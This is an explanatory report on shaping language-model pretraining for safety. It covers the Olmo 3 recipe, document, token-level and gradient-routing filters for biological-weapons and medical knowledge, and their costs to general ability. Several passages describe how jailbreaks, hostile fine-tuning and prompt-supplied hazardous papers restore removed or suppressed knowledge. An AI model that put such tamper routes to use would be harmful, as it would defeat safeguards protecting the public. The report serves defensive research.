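# Designing pretraining for safety, generality and creativity

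## What does pretraining decide, and how would a limit on learning or creativity show?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers train a model by feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicted that text, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output) so that it predicts slightly better. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes trillions of words of web pages, papers and code, and gets from them its command of language, most of its factual knowledge and much of its skill at reasoning and programming.

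Much safety work happens after pretraining, when developers teach the model to behave as an assistant and to refuse certain requests. Developers can do part of this work earlier by choosing which text the model is pretrained on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes this choice as a way to build strong safeguards against harmful abilities and tendencies into a model. But restricting the text might produce a model that knows less, learns more slowly or writes more predictably. Testing for these effects requires some understanding of what happens in pretraining and how a limit would appear in measurements.

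### The stages of one documented recipe

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). The institute also released the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The team counts text in tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text before the model processes it.

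| Stage | 7B model | 32B model | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), some maths and encyclopaedia text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, averaged into one model | Maths, code, questions with answers, sample instructions and reasoning, the best web pages and PDFs |
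| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Long scientific documents (34%), midtraining material (66%) |

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, the Olmo 3 team made a version that reasons step by step before it answers. They fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good solutions to problems.

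Pretraining makes up most of a base model's training. It supplied more than 97 per cent of the tokens that the 7B base model processed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that pretraining took 90–95 per cent of the training computation for the institute's previous family, which had only two stages of base training.

Pretraining does not decide everything, though. The team's 7B model rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on their combined maths score during midtraining, which used less than 2 per cent of the tokens. Its score on multiple-choice questions outside science and maths rose only from 71.9 to 78.2. Part of the difference is that a score of 72 has less room to rise. Still, the results fit the usual view that models gain broad knowledge slowly over the whole corpus, while concentrated training on worked problems can add a skill, or bring out an existing one, quite fast.

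### Tokens, prediction and loss

A token can be a single character or a whole common word. In the Olmo 3 web collection one token covers about four and a half bytes on average, which in English means four or five characters. At each position in a text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 100,000 entries or more. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. This is next-token prediction, and its standard penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

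L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given everything before it. Suppose a text runs "the patient had a high" and the next token is "fever". If the model gave "fever" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals 2 bits. If the model had given it 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 nats, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61. A model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5.

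The formula has no term for truth, harm or originality, so each token in a correct poison recipe counts the same as each token in a correct bread recipe. Plain next-token prediction does, however, push a model towards the full range of continuations in its text, including unusual ones in proportion to how often they appear. If half the documents with that opening continue with "fever" and half with "temperature", the average loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A model that puts all its probability on one has an infinite loss whenever the other appears.

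### Which text, which objective, which order

No developer trains on the unfiltered internet. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They cut the collection by 84.6 per cent by filtering out spam, adult sites, fragments and languages other than English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. They sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, dropped the poorest pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They also removed academic PDFs that contained sensitive personal information, which made up 4.9 per cent of the PDF pool at that point. A filter for dangerous material would be one more step in this process, and the existing steps already have side effects. The team favoured science, maths and code, and attributes a slight decline on general-knowledge tests to that emphasis.

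The second thing a designer controls is the training objective. Olmo 3 mostly uses next-token prediction, but in midtraining the team split half of the documents in one code collection into a beginning, a middle and an end, and trained the model to produce the hidden middle from the text on both sides. Programmers want this skill in a code editor. Other designers change how far ahead the model must predict, or add regularisation, which means penalties or random disturbances that discourage a model from fitting its training text too closely.

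The order of training data matters because the same text can have a different effect early and late in training. The Olmo 3 team saved sample instructions and question-answer pairs for the later stages. They also searched mainly those stages' data for leaked test questions, since earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

Two experimental midtraining runs suggest how much such decisions can matter. Without maths, code and reasoning examples, the maths score fell from 57.3 to 27.5, with almost no gain elsewhere. Without question-and-answer and instruction data, the maths score rose to 60.8, but the score for answering questions in free text fell from 73.1 to 65.9. A safety filter that lowered a general benchmark score by one point would have a small effect by comparison.

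### Abilities that are absent and abilities that are suppressed

An ordinary user cannot tell why a model fails to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The relevant material may have been missing from the pretraining data, or the model may have learned it before the developer trained it to refuse or applied machine unlearning, a family of methods for suppressing knowledge in a finished model.

An attacker can bring back an ability that a model has only been trained to suppress. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards, can overcome refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an attacker can also switch off external filters and fine-tune the model on harmful material. The difference between an absent ability and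 a suppressed one can then be measured as tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to bring the ability back. Bengio and colleagues report that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that in one study of biological hazards, filtering the pretraining text did more than ten times better than post-training methods.

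A failed test alone is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. During midtraining, the Olmo 3 team added instruction data containing the special markers that chat software uses to separate speakers. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it had started to print the markers in its answers, which made the answers unreadable to the grading program. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

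Absence is also a matter of degree, since a model may piece together a missing fact from related knowledge or read it in a document the user supplies. Absence is harder to reverse than suppression, which matters because much hazardous knowledge is dual-use and a vaccine researcher needs it too. A developer can lift a refusal for a vetted laboratory in a day, but has to train the model further to supply what it never learned. The distinction between absence and suppression also applies to creativity. A model that tells the same story ten times may have no other stories, or post-training may have made the others improbable, and the two problems have different remedies.

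### Four measurements of a limit

"Without limiting the model" is too vague to test. It covers four questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Developers check whether a model has kept its performance on the retain domain, the material on which they want no change, as opposed to the forget domain, where the model should do badly. For a filter against bioweapons, the retain domain would include history, programming and most of biology. The checks use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The Olmo 3 suite for base models has 43 of them. Average scores can hide damage. When the Olmo 3 team rebalanced its web text by topic, small test models improved overall but got worse on 13 of 54 tasks. A filter is most likely to damage knowledge close to the forget domain, such as ordinary virology, and a general benchmark may contain only a handful of questions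 on it. Scores also vary by chance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, repeated runs of the same finished model differ with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a one-point loss there is weak evidence of damage.

Measuring generalisation to unfamiliar tasks requires tests that played no part in a model's design. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and did not run their Olmo 3 models on them before release. The precaution was worth taking, because one of the four, DeepMind Math, reversed the ranking of two open models. Olmo 3 7B scored 54.7 and Gaperon 8B scored 16.9 on the maths tests that guided development, but on DeepMind Math Olmo 3 scored 23.7 and Gaperon 34.1. The training data of either model could explain the reversal. For each of the 7,500 training problems in a well-known maths benchmark, Olmo 3's data includes a hundred new problems in the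 same style. Reserved tests still consist of questions with set answers, and it is hard to be sure that a task is unfamiliar, since the team found whole test sets inside popular training collections.

A model can also score well but improve little with further training. Researchers call the capacity to improve under further training plasticity, and they measure it by giving two models the same additional training and comparing the results. The Olmo 3 team made a similar comparison of its candidate midtraining mixtures. Between the first and third rounds, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the gain almost vanished after brief fine-tuning (35.2 against 35.3). The fifth round improved both scores. Such a comparison covers only the kind of further training that was tried, and it cannot easily separate learning something new from bringing out what the model had already learned.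 A single overall plasticity score would also be inadequate for safety, because a developer wants plasticity to be high in the retain domain and low in the forget domain.

Originality and diversity of output get the least attention. The Olmo 3 suites cover maths, code, factual questions, instruction-following and chat, but list no test of either quality. The closest measure gives a model up to 16 attempts at a problem and counts a success if any attempt is correct, so variety raises the score only when it leads to the right answer. Diversity can be measured directly by giving a model the same open-ended prompt many times and counting how many answers differ in meaning. This count needs a measure of quality beside it, because nonsense also scores well. It also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more or less likely, so raising the temperature can increase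 diversity without any change to the model. Originality is harder to measure, because a sentence that software can't find in the training text may still express an old idea.

### Why most evidence comes from small models

Training the 32B version of Olmo 3, through the evaluation of its first reasoning model, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the recipe. A clean test of a filter needs at least two pretraining runs, one with the filter and one without, and the results come weeks after the decision. A mistake in the filter means starting again. Bengio and colleagues call such experiments "expensive, error prone" and slow to give feedback.

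Testing the effect of adding data to pretraining takes less compute than testing the effect of removing it. To judge a new dataset, the Olmo 3 team trained an existing checkpoint on 10 billion more tokens, half from the new source and half from the web, and compared it with a copy that got only web text. A filter can't be tested this way, because the checkpoint has already been trained on the text the filter would remove.

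Researchers therefore test pretraining choices on smaller models. The Olmo 3 team chose its mixture of topics using models with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. Its largest from-scratch data tests used 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the final 32B run took about 1,760 times as much computation as the largest of those tests. Models that small score near chance on many maths, code and multiple-choice tasks, so a data filter that ruined one of those skills would not change the score. To get around this, the team measured the loss on the correct written answer, which does respond at small scale, and found that it ranks models much as the full benchmarks do later on. Their small-scale suite has no equivalent measure for originality.

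Findings can also fail to carry over between models of useful size. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's mixture of long documents in a different model. With everything else constant, this lowered the score on RULER, a test of work with long texts, by 2 to 3 points at every length, whereas the Olmo 3 team had seen gains.

Tests on small models could overstate how well a safety filter protects a larger model, which may be better at inferring the removed material from the text around it. They could also understate how much the filter harms the larger model's abilities, because some advanced abilities that no small model has may depend on the removed text.

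## Can dangerous knowledge be filtered out without lowering general ability?

The most detailed public test suggests that developers can remove much of a model's knowledge of one dangerous subject with little measured loss of general ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. The study provides less evidence about knowledge just outside the removed subject, and about models much more capable than these. Filtering also did little to stop a model from using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt.

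### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of about 1,270 questions, to define what their filter should remove. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover "proxy knowledge", which is harmless in itself but tends to go with knowledge useful for a biological weapon. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which give developers examples of what to remove and what to keep.

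The first step is a blocklist, which the team built by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then check each term for relevance. They kept a term only if the proxy papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences, which ruled out common biology vocabulary. This left 6,178 terms. A simple program searched every document for them, and any document with fewer than two stayed in the corpus without further checks. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents and 91 per cent of the midtraining documents passed this step.

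Keywords can't separate a technical paper from a news story on the same subject, so the second step passes the flagged documents to a classifier. This is a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, that the team trained to sort documents into two groups. Its 198,184 training examples were a mix of the labelled papers, rewrites of those papers as lectures, articles and exams, and web pages that a larger model had labelled. The team included the rewrites because hazardous knowledge on the web doesn't always look like a scientific paper.

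The classifier scores each chunk of a long document between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter removes the whole document. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so even one chunk with a score of 0.02 was enough to remove a document.

They then pretrained new models on what remained. Every model processed 550 billion tokens, so the models with filtered data saw a little of their text twice. The report concentrates on two versions of the filter:

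- The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags. That came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents.
- The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96 per cent. The team filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same.

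Running both filtering steps over the whole corpus took only 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, and about half of that went to generating example documents for the classifier. The weak filter took 0.61 per cent. Testing the filter took much more computation, because each model occupied 128 H100 chips for about five days. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000.

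### What the filtered models lost and kept

O'Brien and colleagues gave the WMDP-Bio questions in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the model picks one of four options. The team dropped 405 questions from this form because three other language models could answer them from the options alone. In the cloze form, the model sees only the question, and its answer is whichever of the four options it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives 25 per cent in both forms.

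Four standard benchmarks measured general ability. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Filter in pretraining / midtraining | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
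|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% |
| Blocklist / blocklist (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% |
| Blocklist / blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% |
| Blocklist and classifier / blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% |

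On the cloze questions, the unfiltered model scored 11.3 points above chance and the model with the weak filter scored 1.8 points above it, so the filter removed 84 per cent of the advantage over guessing. The model with the strong filter scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the weak filter removed half of the advantage and the strong filter removed 42 per cent. Some of the remaining advantage may be real knowledge, and some may be skill at spotting the likely option. The team ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored lower because they had been trained on too few multiple-choice questions. After extra training on nearly 99,000 documents in that format, the filtered and unfiltered models both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

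Filtering lowered general ability little, if at all. With the weak filter, three of the four benchmark scores stayed within half a point of the unfiltered model's. The fourth, LAMBADA, rose by seven points, but this is poor evidence that filtering helps, because the paper elsewhere gives the unfiltered model's score as 51.87 instead of 47.08, which would account for most of the gain. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Each setting had only one model, so a difference of a point or so could be chance.

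The results for ordinary biology are harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU and describe the filters' effects on general abilities as minor, but their claim of no net loss covers only abilities outside biology. The overall MMLU score can't show whether biology suffered, because only four of its 57 subjects cover the relevant biology and medicine. If all subjects counted equally, a ten-point fall in all four would lower the total by only 0.7 points. The separate biology score also leaves out virology and medical genetics, where a vaccine researcher would most likely notice a loss, because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio.

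The models were modest. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, with a score of 52.8. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size from Meta, scored 72.4. Olmo 3 7B trained on more than ten times as many tokens as the team's models. A filter can remove more from a model with more knowledge, but such a model may also have more ways to recover what was removed.

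### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. On WMDP questions about these weapons, accuracy was 33.7 per cent after training on unfiltered text and 30.8 per cent after training on filtered text, each with a margin of 0.4 points.

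The team describes this fall of 2.9 points as a 33 per cent reduction. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets 25 per cent right. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8 points above it. The share of the advantage that survived is:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost 2.9 of 8.7 points, or about a third. That share is imprecise because the differences are small. If the margins of 0.4 are standard errors, the share has a standard error of five or six percentage points. Losing a third is also a modest result for a safeguard. The filtered model would get about three fewer questions right out of 100, and it kept two-thirds of the knowledge that the test could detect.

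On the same scale, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the advantage on multiple-choice questions. The two results are hard to compare because Anthropic's filter covered more kinds of weapons and Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized. They also don't say what share of the text they removed, so they may have filtered more lightly.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss at their chosen threshold in prose, code, maths, or MMLU's general, chemistry and biology questions. They tried several thresholds and seem to have picked this one after seeing the results, which may make it look slightly better than it is. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology, the subjects that the *Deep Ignorance* benchmarks cover least well.

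### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous and 100,000 are about ordinary biology. A classifier scores each document, and the developer considers three thresholds. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Remove documents that score above | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
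|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 980 | 20 | 80,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 250 more hazardous documents but also removes 4,600 harmless ones, about 18 for each hazardous document caught. Lowering it again to 0.01 catches another 130 and removes another 75,000 harmless ones, nearly 580 for each. The developer still keeps 92 per cent of the corpus, but the harmless documents that a classifier mistakes for hazardous ones tend to be on similar subjects. If 70,000 of the 80,000 harmless documents removed were about biology, the model would lose 70 per cent of its biology text and only about 1 per cent of everything else.

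Researchers describe this trade-off with recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous. At the lowest threshold in the example, recall is 98 per cent and precision is about 1 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. On a labelled test set, their blocklist had 98 per cent recall and 44 per cent precision. They did not measure these rates on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they did examine a sample of what the filter removed. Even with the classifier as a second check, the midtraining filter had removed a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a discussion among programmers about protecting their code from copying.

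A more lenient version of the two-step filter, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents and 2.02 per cent of the midtraining documents. The team trained a model on the remaining text and released it, but left it out of the main tests. Testing it the same way would show how much of the protection depends on removing millions of extra documents, and whether keeping them improves the model's performance on ordinary biology.

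Accuracy on a labelled test set doesn't guarantee a good filter either. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful text, using documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. They also tried Sonnet as a second check on the smaller model's decisions. With this combined filter, the trained model's score on weapons knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test set.

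Removing too much data is less of a concern when the useful knowledge in it is often repeated elsewhere. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post reports that the blocklist removed close to a tenth of the training data with little effect on most benchmarks, so the team came to see filtering too little as the more common problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studied removing single words or word fragments instead of documents, offers some support. Its models lost more of the ability they were supposed to keep when filtering was aggressive, but sufficiently large models could learn much of it from the remaining text.

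However, text may not stay so plentiful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when developers have more computing power than fresh text to use it on, the best choice can be not to filter out low-quality text at all. The finding doesn't concern hazardous text, but it suggests that discarding 8 per cent of a corpus could reduce general ability more as developers run short of text. A developer could still have good reasons to accept that loss.

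### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their models resist tampering by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) on about 300 million tokens from the proxy papers. This favoured the attacker, because the papers included those that the WMDP-Bio questions came from.

The filtered models learned from the papers, but after all 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model. This is what EleutherAI means by "tamper-resistant" in its post. The team doesn't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited good data.

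The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a hazardous subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Its effect vanished after a little fine-tuning on the proxy papers and faded quickly even with fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores. One would expect these results if circuit breaking only suppresses the knowledge, while filtering keeps the model from learning most of it. The results are also the basis for the tenfold advantage over post-training methods that Bengio and colleagues cite.

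In absolute terms the barrier is low. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used 300 million tokens, less than 0.06 per cent of the amount the model was trained on. The team concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, and point out that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That argument is stronger for material that was never online, but a pretraining filter removes only text the developer had already collected, much of it from the open web, where an attacker can collect it too.

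O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with errors and mixed the results into midtraining. The rewritten papers seemed to slow the attack slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests they were more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it. The team suspects that text that sounded like biology, even when it was wrong, made the models better at guessing.

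In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with active suppression. They pretrained models on a filtered corpus and, between ordinary training steps, adjusted the parameters to make the models worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Bringing a model with 1 billion parameters to the loss of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as many tokens of medical research after suppression as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also raised the loss on text the models were still meant to predict well, though this trade-off became more favourable in larger models. A legitimate medical laboratory that wanted to restore the knowledge would presumably face the same 20-fold increase.

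### Hazardous facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use missing facts supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers, and gave the models each question with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but scored close to the unfiltered model when they had it.

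EleutherAI describes this as the result a perfect search tool would give, because the prompt contained exactly the right passage and nothing misleading. Real searches are less reliable. Answering one question from one abstract is also much easier than combining many papers into a working plan, and even on this easier task the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The team suggests that background knowledge helps a model use what it reads. If so, filtering might leave a larger gap on harder tasks, but the team didn't test any.

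Circuit breaking did well on this test because it interferes with how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering also made the models harder to trick with sample questions and answers in the prompt. But an attacker who fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstracts got past every defence the team tried, including the combination.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two replies to the problem. First, they argue that an attacker could look up anything the model can, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot that repeats one passage than for an agent that can find, read and compare hundreds of papers by itself. Their second reply applies to companies that keep control of their models. Such a company could give vetted scientists a version connected to a database of dual-use papers and withhold the database from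 everyone else. The filter would then hinder legitimate researchers less, because their version of the model could look up material that had been filtered out of its training data.

### Could a model work out what was removed?

A sceptic of filtering can also argue that a capable model doesn't need the filtered documents. Scientists worked out the dangerous facts from general principles and experiments, and a model that knows enough biology and chemistry might repeat some of their reasoning. Preventing this would mean removing far more biology and chemistry from the training data or weakening the model's ability to reason, and either would ruin the model for legitimate research.

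The argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Someone who understands arithmetic can work out the interest on a loan but not the bank's telephone number. Much laboratory knowledge can't be worked out either, because it records which of many plausible options happened to work. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction, suspecting that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which a model can get only from a small subset of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which it can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead distinguishes broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems to work better, from narrower behaviours.

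The experiments only partly answer the sceptic. The models in *Deep Ignorance* retained a fair amount of general science but did little better than guessing on the cloze questions, so they did not reconstruct the missing facts in that test. But these were base models of modest ability, with no post-training in step-by-step reasoning. The questions also tested factual knowledge and required direct answers, so they could not show whether a model could derive an answer given an hour of reasoning.

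*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger models. This is early evidence that larger models are not already filling the gaps by inference, which should make filtering less effective on them. However, the reduction is measured against unfiltered models, which also learn more from the hazardous text as they grow. A larger filtered model could therefore fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more about the subject than a smaller filtered model does. The absolute level of knowledge matters more when deciding whether to release a model, and models with 1.8 billion parameters are far too small to show what that level would be in the most capable systems.

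## Can the removal be finer than whole documents?

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, although most pages mix subjects. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of a web page about growing vegetables in water that mentions E. coli and salmonella in one sentence. A strict filter would discard the whole page because of that sentence, while a lenient one would keep the sentence along with the gardening advice. Even short passages can matter because models learn from them. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up basic French from training on English pages, a few of which contained a phrase or two of French.

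Researchers have tried two finer methods. One filters individual tokens. The other trains on all the text but confines what the model learns from the sensitive part to parameters the developer can delete or switch off.

### How a token filter works

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain and everything else, including biology, as the retain domain.

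Their first problem was to find examples for training a classifier, since nobody has a large corpus in which every word carries a label. They got the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features already existed for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The labelling took three steps:

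1. One language model wrote a short description of what activates each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the team had 600 medical ones.
2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean).
3. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature at all, and kept spreading until nothing changed. This way the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, and not only "catheter".

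Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the team labelled only a sample and trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens of it. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. It needs both because the words on either side of "virus" determine whether the subject is influenza or computer security. The final version had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues used in their document filter. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which themselves contain mistakes.

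The team tried two ways of treating a flagged token. With loss masking, the model still reads the token as context for what follows, but its prediction of that token doesn't count toward the loss. This keeps sentences intact but lets the model learn something about what the medical words mean. Removal masks the loss and also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, which prevents that learning but leaves the text full of gaps.

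### Token filtering compared with document filtering

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering out between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens, either individually or as whole documents. Among models with the same loss on medical text, which the filtering was meant to remove, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers, so they had lost less of the neighbouring subject.

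The team then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered ones on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 as much computation as the model with token removal, and about 1/30 as much as the model with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

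The difference between 7,000 and 30 exaggerates the practical advantage. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so using many times more computation can lower loss only moderately. Token filtering also acts directly on the loss for medical words, so comparing the methods by loss favors it. The team therefore tested its largest models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance, although the models with token filtering did worse on the American questions. Scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight fall in biology.

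The methods differed more clearly in written answers. On common health questions, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a weaker effect. One filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

An attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't face a 7,000-fold barrier either. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Their baseline was RMU, an unlearning method that works much like circuit breaking. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. An attacker would therefore need about nine times as much text to undo token removal as to undo document filtering. For all the methods, larger models needed less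 retraining as a share of pretraining, and this share fell fastest for RMU.

### Labelling errors and later refusal training

A token filter depends heavily on accurate labels. When the team flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11 per cent of tokens.

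For a subject such as bioweapons, a suitable autoencoder may not have enough relevant features, in which case a developer would need labels from elsewhere. Rathi and Radford instead had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these crude labels made only slightly worse filters. Rathi and Radford also trained a large token classifier on the output of a much weaker one, and it outperformed the weaker one. The same experiment failed with document classifiers. One likely reason is that a token classifier is trained on many words in both medical and ordinary settings, so it can average out mistakes in the labels.

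Filtering might also make a model harder to control, because a model that has never read about a subject might not recognise the requests it should refuse. To test this, the team trained its models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in over-refusal. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

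Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. If so, the method gives a developer only coarse control. Their filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore find it hard to make a model discuss one removed subject and refuse another.

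### Confining knowledge instead of discarding it

Any text that a filter's classifier misses trains the whole model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the sensitive text and controlling which parts of the network learn from it.

After each prediction, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The program normally uses the gradient to adjust every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by a mask that depends on the text. A value of 1 leaves a part unchanged, and a value of 0 blocks it. If the mask lets virology text adjust only one region of the network, the developer can delete that region after training.

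The region can also pick up related material that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity. After training, that dimension was associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento too. They call this effect absorption. Once a region becomes useful for a subject, it helps predict other text on that subject. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the subject.

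Absorption could give routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. The team tested this on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When some of those stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did. But routing also raised the loss on other stories, and the increase grew with the share of text routed.

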